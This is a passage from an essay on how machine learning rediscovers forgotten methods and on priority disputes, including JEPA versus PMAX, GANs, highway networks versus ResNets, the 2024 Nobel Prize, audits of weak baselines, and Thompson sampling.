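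To detect rediscovery, the queries would also have to use the vocabulary of other fields. For example, a query about attention would have to describe it as averaging known values by similarity to find the work of Nadaraya and Watson. The search should have no cutoff date and should include textbooks, theses and work in languages other than English.

People would still have to make the final judgment. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) tested ten automatic novelty metrics by altering the collection of earlier papers and checking whether a paper's score changed as it should. Two metrics that compare the meaning of texts almost always gave a lower score when the collection contained a copy or paraphrase of the paper. But when Liu and Zhai reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them over several earlier papers, the scores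 fell only 66% and 53% of the time. An old method in another field's notation would probably be at least as hard to recognize.

Two experts should independently compare the new paper with each older paper that is a serious candidate for a match. At least one of them should come from the older paper's field. They should write both methods in the same notation and decide whether the match is an exact equivalence, a special case, a shared idea or a mere resemblance. The study should report a separate rate for each category, since a single figure would depend almost entirely on whether it included shared ideas. The experts should also record whether the new paper cites the old one and, if so, whether it describes the connection correctly.

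Any search will miss some equivalents. One way to estimate how many is to include papers with known equivalents, such as the one on the bat algorithm, without telling the searchers. If they find only 60% of these, they have probably missed many of the others too.

Another way to estimate the total is to have two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 repeats, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's cases, so its 15 cases are probably about half of all repeats, for a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain unfound. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if some cases are hard for both teams to find, such as those where the earlier work is a forgotten thesis in Finnish.

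To separate rediscovery from knowing reuse, the researchers would also have to ask the authors what they had read. Some authors won't answer or won't remember, so this part of the result would be the least certain. The answers might be more reliable if conferences asked every author about the closest earlier work at submission, before anyone had found a match.

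## Who deserves credit

Disputes over credit in machine learning usually mix four questions, and documents answer some of them much better than others:

- Who published first? Dated papers normally settle this, once people agree on which versions of the methods to compare.
- Did the later authors know of the earlier work? A citation or a letter can prove that they did, but a missing citation doesn't prove that they didn't.
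- Should they have cited it? This depends on how closely the methods match, and on when the later authors learned of the earlier one.
- Who caused the later progress? Papers show whom people cited and what they built on, but not what would have happened without a particular paper.

Schmidhuber has started many of the best-known disputes. He usually names the exact paper he thinks others overlooked, so readers can check his claims one at a time.

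### JEPA and predictability maximization

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a way for a system to learn how the world works mainly by watching it. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a driver doesn't need to. A JEPA therefore doesn't predict the next piece of a video in full. It turns two related inputs x and y, such as successive pieces of video, into simplified descriptions s(x) and s(y), called representations, and predicts one from the other. Its error is

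D(s(y), Pred(s(x), z))

where D measures distance, Pred is the predictor, and z is an optional variable for whatever x leaves open. If x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, z can stand for the branch it takes.

The networks could bring this error to zero by giving every input the same representation, a failure called collapse. LeCun therefore set four goals for training. s(x) should contain as much information as possible about x, s(y) should contain as much as possible about y, s(y) should be easy to predict from s(x), and z should contain as little information as possible.

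Thirty years earlier, Schmidhuber and Prelinger (1992), in *Discovering Predictable Classifications*, had started from a similar problem. Someone who hears "Henrietta eats" can't tell what the next word will be, but it is probably a food. They wanted networks to discover classes like "food", which are predictable without being so broad that they include everything. One network, T₁, sees the first input and tries to predict what the other network, T₂, will output for the second. Their mismatch is

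M = Σ ‖T₁(x) − T₂(y)‖²

summed over the training pairs. T₂ minimizes

εM + (1 − ε)D₂

where ε is between 0 and 1, and D₂ is a penalty for giving different inputs similar outputs. In a symmetric version, T₁ has such a penalty too.

The penalty is there to prevent collapse. Suppose there are two training pairs. If both networks always output 0.5, M is zero. M is also zero if they output 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, but then the output identifies the pair. The penalty steers the networks toward this second solution.

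Schmidhuber now calls the method PMAX, for predictability maximization. Here is how the two proposals compare:

| Part | PMAX, 1992 | JEPA, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| what is predicted | the other network's output | the other input's representation |
| separate predictor | none, since T₁ outputs the prediction itself | optional |
| variable for what the first input leaves open | none | optional |
| ways to prevent collapse | spread out the outputs, reconstruct the input from them, or make each output unit hard to predict from the others | several, including keeping each component's variance above a threshold and the correlations between components near zero |
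| use in planning | none | stacked JEPAs predict at several time scales |

LeCun notes that simple JEPAs can omit the predictor, which forces the two representations to be equal. If such a JEPA also has no latent variable z and measures squared distance, its error is ‖s(y) − s(x)‖², the same term that PMAX sums in M. Both methods also have terms that prevent collapse, but the formulas for these mostly differ.

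The variable z is a real addition because it lets a JEPA represent both branches of the road as possible futures. PMAX can handle an unpredictable fact only by leaving it out, as the class "food" leaves out which food Henrietta eats.

In a March 2026 note, "Who invented JEPA?", Schmidhuber called JEPA "essentially identical" to PMAX, as DeSegur quotes him. The claim is fair for the simplest kind of JEPA but too strong for the whole proposal. Some later systems, however, are closer to PMAX's 1992 objective than LeCun's general description is. According to DeSegur, LeWorldModel, a JEPA from 2026, trains with just two terms, a prediction error and a penalty that prevents collapse, although its predictor also takes an agent's actions into account.

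Schmidhuber's explanation, which Lifeboat Foundation reposted, weakens his case in two places. As the simplest example of PMAX, he picks the version in which a network reconstructs its raw input from its output. LeCun wanted to avoid this kind of reconstruction, so the other versions would have been better examples. Schmidhuber also writes that "non-generative" PMAX outperformed the "generative" IMAX, an earlier method by Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton, on a stereo vision task. The 1992 paper doesn't support either part of that claim.

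In that task, each network saw a strip of four random bits and a copy shifted one place to the left or right. The two networks saw different strips with the same shift, so their inputs had only the direction of the shift in common. PMAX found it in all ten runs, after 100,000 examples. When the networks shared one set of weights, 20,000 to 50,000 were enough. Schmidhuber and Prelinger called PMAX's performance "comparable" to that of IMAX. The advantage they claimed for PMAX was that it didn't need training layer by layer or manual changes to the learning rate. By their description, IMAX maximizes the information that two networks' outputs share, so it doesn't generate anything.

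### What LeCun did and didn't credit

LeCun's paper begins with a disclaimer that almost all of its ideas are old and that it "does not claim priority for any of them", but the next page lists JEPA among its main contributions. Near the end, LeCun suggests that one of the original contributions may be a family of training methods whose representations are "simultaneously informative and predictable". Schmidhuber and Prelinger were aiming for something very close to that, and the disclaimer doesn't cancel LeCun's claim to originality.

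Schmidhuber and Prelinger weren't the first to have this aim either. They wrote that Becker and Hinton's 1989 method corresponds to finding "mutually predictable yet informative input transformations". LeCun credits a 1992 paper by Becker and Hinton as the first of its kind. He therefore cited the older related method but left out Schmidhuber and Prelinger's, whose formula is closer to JEPA's.

Nothing in LeCun's paper shows whether he knew of PMAX when he wrote it. In a 2022 ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said he had posted the draft on OpenReview to get comments and "perhaps additional references" before revising it. Schmidhuber soon posted a long critique there, which gave LeCun a chance to learn of PMAX. DeSegur quotes LeCun's answer that he didn't want a "sterile dispute" that would mean going through 160 references.

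If DeSegur is right that this critique was essentially the same as the 2026 note, LeCun could have known about PMAX as early as July 2022. Eleven months later, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes by Anna Dawid and LeCun, pointed out that researchers had explored related ideas in 1992, but cited only Becker and Hinton. LeCun understandably didn't want to check 160 references, but PMAX was the one that mattered most for JEPA, and he should have cited it once he knew of it.

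In April 2026, after a complaint about a lecture at Brown University, LeCun replied on LinkedIn, "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." A world model predicts what will happen next, often in response to an agent's actions. LeCun traced the idea to control theorists of the 1950s and 1960s, and credited Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow with using neural networks this way before Schmidhuber. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to have invented world models, but Schmidhuber made the narrower claim that his February 1990 report was the first to use the term "world model" for a neural network that makes predictions. More importantly, LeCun's reply doesn't address PMAX, since this way of training world models could date from 1992 even if the models themselves are older. On JEPA itself, LeCun answered with the joke about f(x) = 0.

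LeCun has a much stronger claim to having made the method work. Schmidhuber and Prelinger tested their version on inputs of at most eight bits and wrote that it "remains to be seen" how well it would scale. According to DeSegur, I-JEPA, the first large system of this kind, learned from the ImageNet photographs in under 72 hours on 16 graphics processors in 2023. LeCun traces its development through a 1994 network that compared signatures and through work by his own and Hinton's groups in the 2000s. Schmidhuber reports that Michal Valko, who led work on BYOL, a related 2020 system, praised PMAX in 2026 and listed many similarities to later methods. Valko's list is good evidence that the methods match, but it doesn't show that PMAX influenced anyone.

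### Generative adversarial networks and artificial curiosity

A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces new data, such as pictures, that resemble its training data. Ian Goodfellow and seven colleagues introduced it in 2014. One network, the generator G, turns random numbers z into a picture. Another, the discriminator D, looks at a picture and estimates the probability that it is real. They compete over the value

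V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real picture and E means an average. The discriminator tries to raise V by recognizing which pictures are real, and the generator tries to lower it by fooling the discriminator.

Suppose 80% of the real pictures show cats and 20% show dogs, while the generator makes equal numbers of each. If its pictures are otherwise perfect, the best discriminator gives a cat picture a 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%, probability of being real, and a dog picture 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. The generator can then do better by making more cats. Once its proportions match the real ones, the discriminator gives every picture a 50% probability and the generator can't improve further. Goodfellow and his coauthors proved that, against the best discriminator, V is lowest only when the generated data have the same distribution as the real data.

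In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019) argued that GANs are an application of his earlier method. In artificial curiosity, one network chooses actions and another predicts their effects. The predictor is trained to reduce its error and the first network is trained to increase it, so the first network learns to choose actions whose effects the predictor hasn't learned yet. To get a GAN, Schmidhuber treats a picture as the first network's action and defines its effect as 1 if the picture belongs to a given set and 0 if it doesn't, which makes the predictor the discriminator.

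Half of the match works well. A generated picture has the effect 0, so the discriminator's error grows as it rates the picture more likely to be real. A generator trained to increase this error is therefore trained to fool the discriminator. Measuring the error with logarithms gives the second half of V.

For the first half of V, a GAN also shows the discriminator real pictures, which the generator didn't make. If the discriminator saw only generated pictures, the effect would practically always be 0, and it could predict 0 every time without learning what a cat looks like. So to get from curiosity to a GAN, one must add real pictures as well as define the effect. The real pictures make the generator imitate real data. Curiosity in its general form has no tendency to imitate. An agent that seeks prediction errors can get stuck watching random noise, and in 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward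 to how much the predictor improves.

A 2010 blog post by Olli Niemitalo was a closer precedent for GANs. It described training a generator against a discriminator to fill in missing data, but Niemitalo didn't build the system. Schmidhuber's paper therefore dates GANs to "2010-2014".

### Predictability minimization

Schmidhuber had also published a different adversarial method, predictability minimization, in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (1992). He used it to find codes with little redundancy. An encoder turns an input into several numbers, and for each number, a predictor is trained to guess it from the others, while the encoder is trained to make the guesses fail. If the encoder succeeds completely, no number contains any information about the others.

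Goodfellow and his coauthors cited this method in the conference version of their paper and gave three differences. Schmidhuber and Prelinger's paper, which used predictability minimization as one of its ways to prevent collapse, helps to check them:

- Goodfellow and his coauthors wrote that competition is the only thing that trains a GAN, while predictability minimization merely adjusts a network that is learning some other task. That is true of Schmidhuber and Prelinger's system, but Schmidhuber's original paper treated finding the codes as a goal in itself.
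- They wrote that the networks compete differently. In predictability minimization the competition is over single numbers, while a generator makes a whole picture for the discriminator to examine. This is the most important difference, because an encoder turns data into a code and a generator turns random numbers into data.
- They wrote that a GAN is a minimax game, in which one side minimizes what the other maximizes, and that predictability minimization isn't. This is wrong. In Schmidhuber and Prelinger's formula, the predictors minimize a squared error that the encoder tries to increase. Schmidhuber corrected the mistake in 2019.

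GANs and predictability minimization share an idea, but neither is a special case of the other. Goodfellow and his coauthors credited predictability minimization in the final version of their paper, though they described it partly incorrectly. They didn't cite artificial curiosity, which seems excusable in 2014 because its similarity to GANs is hard to see and Schmidhuber published his detailed argument for it only five years later. A history of GANs written today should mention artificial curiosity.

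Schmidhuber interrupted Goodfellow's session on GANs at NeurIPS 2016 to complain that Goodfellow had overlooked his work. Analytics India Magazine reports that researchers generally sided with Goodfellow, arguing that having an idea doesn't earn someone credit for other people's work decades later. That argument is about who caused the progress, and it would not excuse an incorrect description of Schmidhuber's predictability minimization.

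### Residual networks and highway networks

In a third dispute, the two papers came out only seven months apart, and the later one cites the earlier. Adding layers to a neural network makes it more powerful up to a point, but by 2015 researchers had found that very deep networks were hard to train. During backpropagation, the signal used to adjust each layer first passes through all the later layers. If each later layer halves the signal, only about a thousandth of it is left after ten layers.

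In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber proposed highway networks. Each layer calculates a new value H(x), and a gate T(x), between 0 and 1, decides how much of it to use:

y = T(x)H(x) + (1 − T(x))x

When the gate is close to 0, the layer passes on its input almost unchanged, so signals can travel through many layers. The design adapts the gates of long short-term memory, a network for sequences that Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. Srivastava and his coauthors trained networks with up to 100 layers to recognize handwritten digits.

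In December 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft published residual networks, or ResNets, whose layers have no gate:

y = F(x) + x

The ResNet researchers won the 2015 ImageNet image recognition competition with an entry based on a 152-layer network, and their paper became one of the most cited of the century.

Schmidhuber describes a ResNet as a highway network with its gates always open. Whether this is correct depends on which highway formula one uses. Srivastava and his coauthors first wrote down a general version with two separate gates:

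y = T(x)H(x) + C(x)x

Setting both gates to 1 gives a ResNet, so ResNets are a special case of this formula. But for simplicity, Srivastava and his coauthors then set C to 1 − T, and the networks they trained had this restriction. With a single gate, T and C can't both be 1. The nearest equivalent is a gate fixed at one half, which gives

y = ½H(x) + ½x

This halves the direct path at every layer, so after 100 layers almost nothing of the original input is left on that path.

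Kaiming He and his colleagues compared ResNets with gated and scaled versions in 2016, using networks with 110 layers on a standard set of small images. The ordinary ResNet misclassified 6.6% of the test images. Halving both the skip connection and the residual before adding them raised the error to 12.4%. With gates like those of a highway network, the best result was 8.7%, and many of the starting values they tried for the gates didn't work at all. He's group had a stake in ResNets doing better, and Schmidhuber's group later reported that highway networks do about as well as ResNets on ImageNet. Removing the gates may therefore have mattered less for the best achievable accuracy than for making very deep networks easier to get working, which is still valuable because it saves users from tuning gates.

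Documents settle most of this dispute. Highway networks came first, and Kaiming He and his colleagues knew of them before publishing. They called highway networks "concurrent", explained that their own shortcuts have no gates or parameters, and noted that highway networks hadn't yet shown better accuracy at depths above 100 layers. The papers don't show when He's group had the idea, so "concurrent" may describe the research accurately even though the publication dates differ. The remaining disagreement is about how much credit a simplification deserves. Citation counts don't settle it, because researchers who use a ResNet will naturally cite the ResNet paper, however much or little its authors took from highway networks.

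akmaier points out in *Five Months in Munich* that the 2017 Transformer paper found a particular combination of attention, positional information, normalization and a training recipe, arranged to suit the hardware. Someone who published one of these parts earlier deserves credit for that part, but not for finding a combination that worked so well.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Critics mainly objected that others, in particular the Japanese mathematician Shun'ichi Amari, had made some of these discoveries first.

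Hopfield's best-known contribution, from 1982, is a network that works as a memory. Each unit is either +1 or −1. Storing the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) means setting the weight between any two units to the product of their values in the pattern, so the first and second units have a weight of −1, and the first and third a weight of 1. If the network then starts at (1, 1, 1, −1), with an error in the second position, each unit adds up the other units' values, multiplied by the weights, and takes the sign of the total. The second unit's total is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so it switches to −1. The others stay as they are, which recovers the pattern.

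In 1972, Amari had already published a network like Hopfield's that stores patterns in the same way, and had analyzed when those patterns are stable. One difference is that Amari's units all update at once, while Hopfield's update one at a time. Suppose two units have a weight of −1 between them and both start at 1. If they update together, both switch to −1, then both switch back, and this repeats forever. If they update one at a time, the first switches to −1 and then neither changes again.

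Hopfield used this to prove something general. He defined the energy of the network as

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. When units update one at a time, E never rises, so the network must eventually settle. In the example with four units, E falls from 0 to −6 as the network corrects the error. Physicists already used the same formula for magnetic materials, and they could now apply their methods to memory, for example to calculate how many patterns a network can store.

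Amari therefore has priority for the memory, and Hopfield for the argument that made it attractive to physicists. William Little had also connected such networks with magnetism in 1974. Hopfield discussed Little's model in his 1982 paper, but thought its formal similarity to his own was limited.

Hinton's prize was mainly for the Boltzmann machine, which he developed with Terrence Sejnowski and others in the 1980s. It uses the same energy function as Hopfield's network, but its units switch at random, and some of them are hidden. Training strengthens the connection between two units if they are on together more often when the network is given data than when it runs freely. In a December 2024 report, "A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism", Schmidhuber objected that Hopfield and Hinton had republished other people's methods without proper credit. He also pointed out that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin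 Lapa had trained networks with several layers in Soviet Ukraine in 1965.

The dates support much of this complaint, but they don't show that Hopfield or Hinton knowingly took someone else's work, as the word "plagiarism" implies. Ivakhnenko and Lapa's earlier work also isn't a strong objection to the Boltzmann machine, since they trained their layers quite differently.

A better objection is to the prize citation's claim about causes. Hardly any current AI system contains a Hopfield network or a Boltzmann machine, and nearly all rely on backpropagation, which Hinton says he didn't invent. The usual defense is that these networks had an indirect effect. Hopfield's paper brought physicists into the field, and in 2006 Hinton and his students revived interest in deep networks by using a simplified Boltzmann machine to prepare them for training. Researchers soon found they could skip this step.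 In his Nobel lecture, Hinton compared Boltzmann machines to an enzyme, which helps a reaction along and is no longer needed afterwards.

Nobody can test whether Amari's paper, published ten years before Hopfield's, would have had the same effect if Hopfield's had never appeared. But the Nobel committee could have honored both men, because its rules allow up to three winners and it named only two. Those rules also keep nominations and deliberations secret for 50 years, so outsiders can't find out before the mid-2070s whether anyone nominated Amari, or why he didn't share the prize.

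## Whether forgetting earlier work slows progress

People who say that forgetting slows machine learning down usually have one or more of three costs in mind:

- Duplicated work: researchers spend time deriving and testing something that somebody has already published.
- Missed results: researchers don't learn what others proved about a method under its old name, or how it fails.
- Weak comparisons: researchers leave a strong older method out of their experiments, or run it badly, so that a new method looks better than it is.

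Most of the systematic evidence is about weak comparisons with older methods, because anyone with the code and data can tune the old method properly and run the experiment again. Duplicated work is much harder to measure because papers don't record how long the later group spent or what it would have done instead. It is also much harder to show that a missed result did harm, which requires finding the old theorem or warning, checking that it applies to the new version, and finding people who went wrong without it.

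Weak comparisons and rediscoveries are separate problems. Someone can invent a new method and test it against a badly tuned old one, or reinvent a fifty-year-old method and test it properly. Audits of comparisons measure how much authors exaggerate progress, and forgetting earlier work is only one possible reason for the exaggeration.

### Recommendation and image search

A recommender system predicts which films, products or articles a person will like. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that used neural networks to produce short lists of recommendations. They asked the authors for missing code or data, waited 30 days, and reproduced seven of the papers. They then ran simple older methods on the same data, trying 35 settings for each, and kept the neural networks at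 the settings their papers had reported as best.

Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh beat the simple methods, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

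One of the seven was a "collaborative memory network" from 2018. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the correct item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the network. On two other datasets, the best simple method beat the network by about 1.5 percentage points.

The network's inventors had not forgotten the older methods. They had compared it with a nearest-neighbor method, which recommends items similar to those a person already chose, but they left out a correction called shrinkage. With the correction, the similarity of items i and j is

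rᵢ·rⱼ / (‖rᵢ‖‖rⱼ‖ + h)

where rᵢ records which users chose item i and h is a constant. Suppose one person bought two obscure books that nobody else bought. Without h, their similarity is 1, the maximum, and so is that of two bestsellers that the same 100 people bought. If h is 10, the similarity of the obscure books falls to 1/11, or 0.09, while that of the bestsellers falls only to 100/110, or 0.91. Without shrinkage, the method takes coincidences too seriously.

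In metric learning, researchers train a network to place similar images close together, so a program can find a picture by looking at its neighbors. Most of the research is about the loss, the formula that training minimizes. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 13 losses from 2006 to 2019, and also tested one of them with a special way of choosing training examples. They used the same network and image processing throughout, searched for good settings for each method over 50 rounds, and trained each method ten times with the best settings found.

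Many papers had reported that their new loss more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006 that pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart. With equal tuning, the gap nearly disappeared. These are the percentages of searches in which the nearest image was of the right class:

| Images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best newer method |
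|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| cars | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| products | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

The best newer methods were no better than those from 2006 on the bird dataset, but they were three to four points ahead on the other two. JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* summarized this result as no improvement since 2006.

Some of the low figures for the old losses seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the available information. A batch of 32 images contains 496 pairs, and the paper's version of the contrastive loss would have trained on 16 of them. Most later authors copied these figures instead of running the old losses themselves. Musgrave and colleagues also mention a loss with three names (N-Pairs, InfoNCE and NT-Xent), but relabeling did not cause the low figures, since the contrastive loss was known by its usual name.

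However, metric learning papers had consistently left losses from face recognition out of their experiments. Nothing about these losses is specific to faces, and the best losses for cars and products were among them.

### Simulating fluids

Partial differential equations describe how air and water move. Mathematicians have spent decades developing methods to solve them approximately, and machine learning researchers hope neural networks can solve them faster. For *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every paper up to April 2023 that compared a neural network's speed with a standard method's on a fluid-related equation. They left out one popular type of network because researchers already knew it was slower. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed the network was better.

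They checked these 76 against two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run much faster on a coarser grid if a rougher answer is acceptable, so it is unfair to compare the speed of a less accurate neural network with that of a solver on its most precise setting. The second is to compare against an efficient solver for the equation in question.

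In 60 of the 76 papers (79%), the comparison broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the experiments with stronger baselines, and the standard method won in seven of them. Here are four of the ten:

| Original claim for the neural network | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
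| 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The ten were mostly highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, so the results may not hold for harder ones.

Forgetting could explain only about 22 of the 60 unfair comparisons, those in which the researchers may not have known of a better method. By McGreivy and Hakim's ratings, 25 used a solver much less efficient than the best available, but three of these reported a stronger baseline elsewhere in the paper. The other 35 clearly broke only the rule about equal accuracy, often by comparing the network's speed with that of the solver that had produced its training data, which the researchers must have known. McGreivy and Hakim do think that a lack of expertise in numerical methods contributed.

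They also found signs of selective reporting, in which authors have not forgotten the older method but leave out an unfavorable comparison with it. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 61 mentioned speed or cost in the abstract, compared with only five of 60 papers on the type of network already known to be slower.

### Pruning neural networks

Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing some of its weights. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero, trains the rest a little more to recover the lost accuracy, and repeats. For *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues collected 81 papers, all but two published since 2010, to find out which method was best.

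"What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?", a 2020 review by Davis Blalock and colleagues, could not determine how much pruning methods had improved. The papers it covered used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most popular combination of the two appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers made no comparison with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter made just one. Blalock's adviser, John Guttag, told a journalist that the uneven comparisons might explain the lack of clear progress: "If you can't measure something, it's hard to make it better."

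Pruning is also a field with real rediscoveries. Researchers had already studied it extensively by the mid-1990s, but apart from two famous papers, later authors almost completely ignored this work. Blalock and colleagues name three older ideas that came back:

- removing the smallest weights, which Janowsky published in 1989 and Han and colleagues reintroduced in 2015
- a way of scoring how much each weight matters, which Mozer and Smolensky published in 1989 and Lee and colleagues reintroduced in 2019
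- letting removed weights return, which Tresp and colleagues described in 1997 and He and colleagues reintroduced in 2018

It is hard to say how much this forgetting slowed progress. Removing small weights is an obvious idea, so rediscovering it probably took little time. The older papers could have supplied baselines, but the audit doesn't show that their methods would have outperformed newer ones. Authors also neglected recent work, and for dozens of modern methods, no later paper included a comparison. Groups that don't test against recent methods are unlikely to test against one from 1989, even if they have read about it.

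### How things stand in 2026

These audits are no longer recent, and such results can go out of date quickly. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a short summary of several audits, mentions one in which long short-term memory, the 1997 network for sequences, beat newer designs at language modeling once researchers had tuned it. Transformers soon overtook it. Comparison with a properly tuned old method can show that recent papers made little progress, but it can't show that the next one will fail too.

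Oh's 2026 study covers more recent models. On a well-known language model benchmark, 39% of comparisons between leading models failed at least one of the study's three checks, and on a forecasting benchmark, 75% did. The top two models were less than 2% apart on each of the ten benchmarks. Adding tasks would not necessarily lower the failure rate, which was about the same on the language benchmark with 7 subjects as with all 57.

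Oh compared current models with one another, so the study shows that narrow leads are still unreliable but does not show that authors still neglect older methods. Its benchmarks of data in tables do include an older method, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and dates from around 2000. Gradient boosting does best on some kinds of dataset and neural networks do best on others. Because both are on the same leaderboard, nobody has to rediscover that the older method is still good.

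Of the three harms, weak comparisons have by far the strongest evidence. Four teams found them in four different areas, and when three of them reran experiments, large claimed gains shrank or disappeared. Simpler methods can also sometimes match sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting neural networks. But much of the harm from weak comparisons comes from poor tuning, copied figures and the rewards for positive results, and would remain even if everyone knew the older literature.

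The evidence that researchers miss results by forgetting earlier work consists of single cases. For example, Smolensky's 1990 analysis of interference turned out to apply to linear Transformers. Such cases can be convincing, and recognizing an old method has also given researchers useful theorems about learning from human preferences, but nobody has counted how often this happens. The claim that duplicated work slows progress has the weakest support, because there are many examples of duplication but almost no measurements of the time lost.

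### Thompson's rule

Forgetting could also delay the use of a good idea. Thompson sampling seems to be an example, because William Thompson published it in 1933 and technology companies adopted it widely only after 2010.

Suppose a doctor tries treatments A and B on one patient each, and A works but B fails. B may have failed by chance, so it would be rash to give everyone A. But if the doctor keeps giving each treatment to half the patients, many may get the worse one. Thompson proposed giving the next patient A with a probability equal to the probability that A is better.

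To calculate this, assume that at the start every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After one success, the probability density of A's success rate a is 2a. After one failure, the density of B's success rate b is 2(1 − b), so the probability that b is below a given a is 2a − a². Averaging over all values of a gives

∫ 2a(2a − a²) da = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The next patient therefore gets A with a probability of 83%. If A works again, the probability rises to 90% for the patient after that. If A fails, it drops to 70%.

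A computer can follow the rule without working out the integral. For each treatment, it randomly draws a success rate that is plausible given the results so far, then picks the treatment with the higher draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. Thompson's rule picks the first 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second practically never. This makes sense because the third option might still be the best, while the second almost certainly isn't.

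According to Russo and colleagues, academic researchers largely ignored Thompson sampling until recently, although several people rediscovered it independently, including Jeremy Wyatt in a 1997 doctoral thesis and Malcolm Strens in 2000. Chapelle and Li called it "surprisingly unpopular" in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011) and compared it with the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which picks the option whose success rate could plausibly be highest. In a simulation with ten changing items and a million choices, UCB lost about 24,100 successes compared with always choosing the best item, while Thompson sampling lost about 9,100.

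In the same year, Agrawal and Goyal proved in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) that the rule's expected losses grow only with the logarithm of the number of choices made, so mistakes become rarer over time. Companies including Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Netflix have since used it. *Machine learning applications in drug development* describes the revival as a rediscovery by the machine learning community, but Chapelle and Li cited Thompson's paper, so they at least knew they were reviving an old method.

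### What an earlier revival could have gained

Thompson wanted to spare patients the worse treatment. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) simulates a trial in which one treatment works for 30% of patients and the other for 45%. If the rule moved 20 out of every 100 patients to the better treatment, about three more would recover. But the group on the worse treatment would be smaller, which usually makes it harder to tell whether the difference is real. Another adaptive design in the paper needed only 14 to 26 patients per treatment instead of 42 to 100, but was much more likely to miss a real difference.

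Medical statisticians hadn't forgotten Thompson, either. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, his idea helped motivate the play-the-winner rule, an influential early method that keeps using a treatment until it fails. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a statistician whose 1971 dissertation led to a proposal for similar trials recalls that clinical researchers "strongly disagreed".

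A 1985 trial tested a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs have failed. Its adaptive rule assigned 11 babies to the machine and one to the usual treatment. All 11 survived and the other baby died. People argued for years about whether one baby was enough for a comparison, and better knowledge of Thompson's paper would not have settled that dispute. *Implementing Response-Adaptive Randomisation in Stratified Rare-disease Trials* (2024) says the controversy limited the use of adaptive randomization for the next 20 years.

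Reviving Thompson sampling earlier might have helped websites more, but they already had other methods. Chapelle and Li also ran a more realistic test, with real ads and simulated clicks. Thompson sampling lost 3.8%, the best version of UCB lost 4.1%, and always showing the most promising ad lost 5.0%. The gain over methods companies could already use was probably worthwhile for a large advertising business, but it was much smaller than the first simulation suggests.

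### Whether old ideas had to wait

A common reply to complaints about neglected methods is that old ideas had to wait for data and computing power, so knowing about them sooner would have changed little. This is largely right for Thompson sampling on the web. Russo and colleagues contrast online ads with a highway billboard, which might change only every few months. A website can show each visitor a different ad and record every click, which makes small experiments easy to run. Web traffic did not exist before the 1990s. Sokolova and colleagues add that advances in computation made Thompson sampling easy to apply to almost any kind of payoff. The avoidable delay was therefore probably closer to 15 years than to 78.

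Chapelle and Li suspected that people avoided Thompson sampling because so little theory supported it. Agrawal and Goyal's proof required no web traffic, so someone who took the method seriously in the 1980s might have found a similar proof. Companies could then have started using the method as soon as they had enough visitors.

The argument that old methods had to wait for enough data or computing power is strongest for methods that need a lot of either, such as backpropagation in large neural networks. It doesn't hold for most of the weak comparisons. Nearest-neighbor recommenders and pruning the smallest weights, for example, run easily on any computer that can train a modern network.

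### Large fields and new ideas

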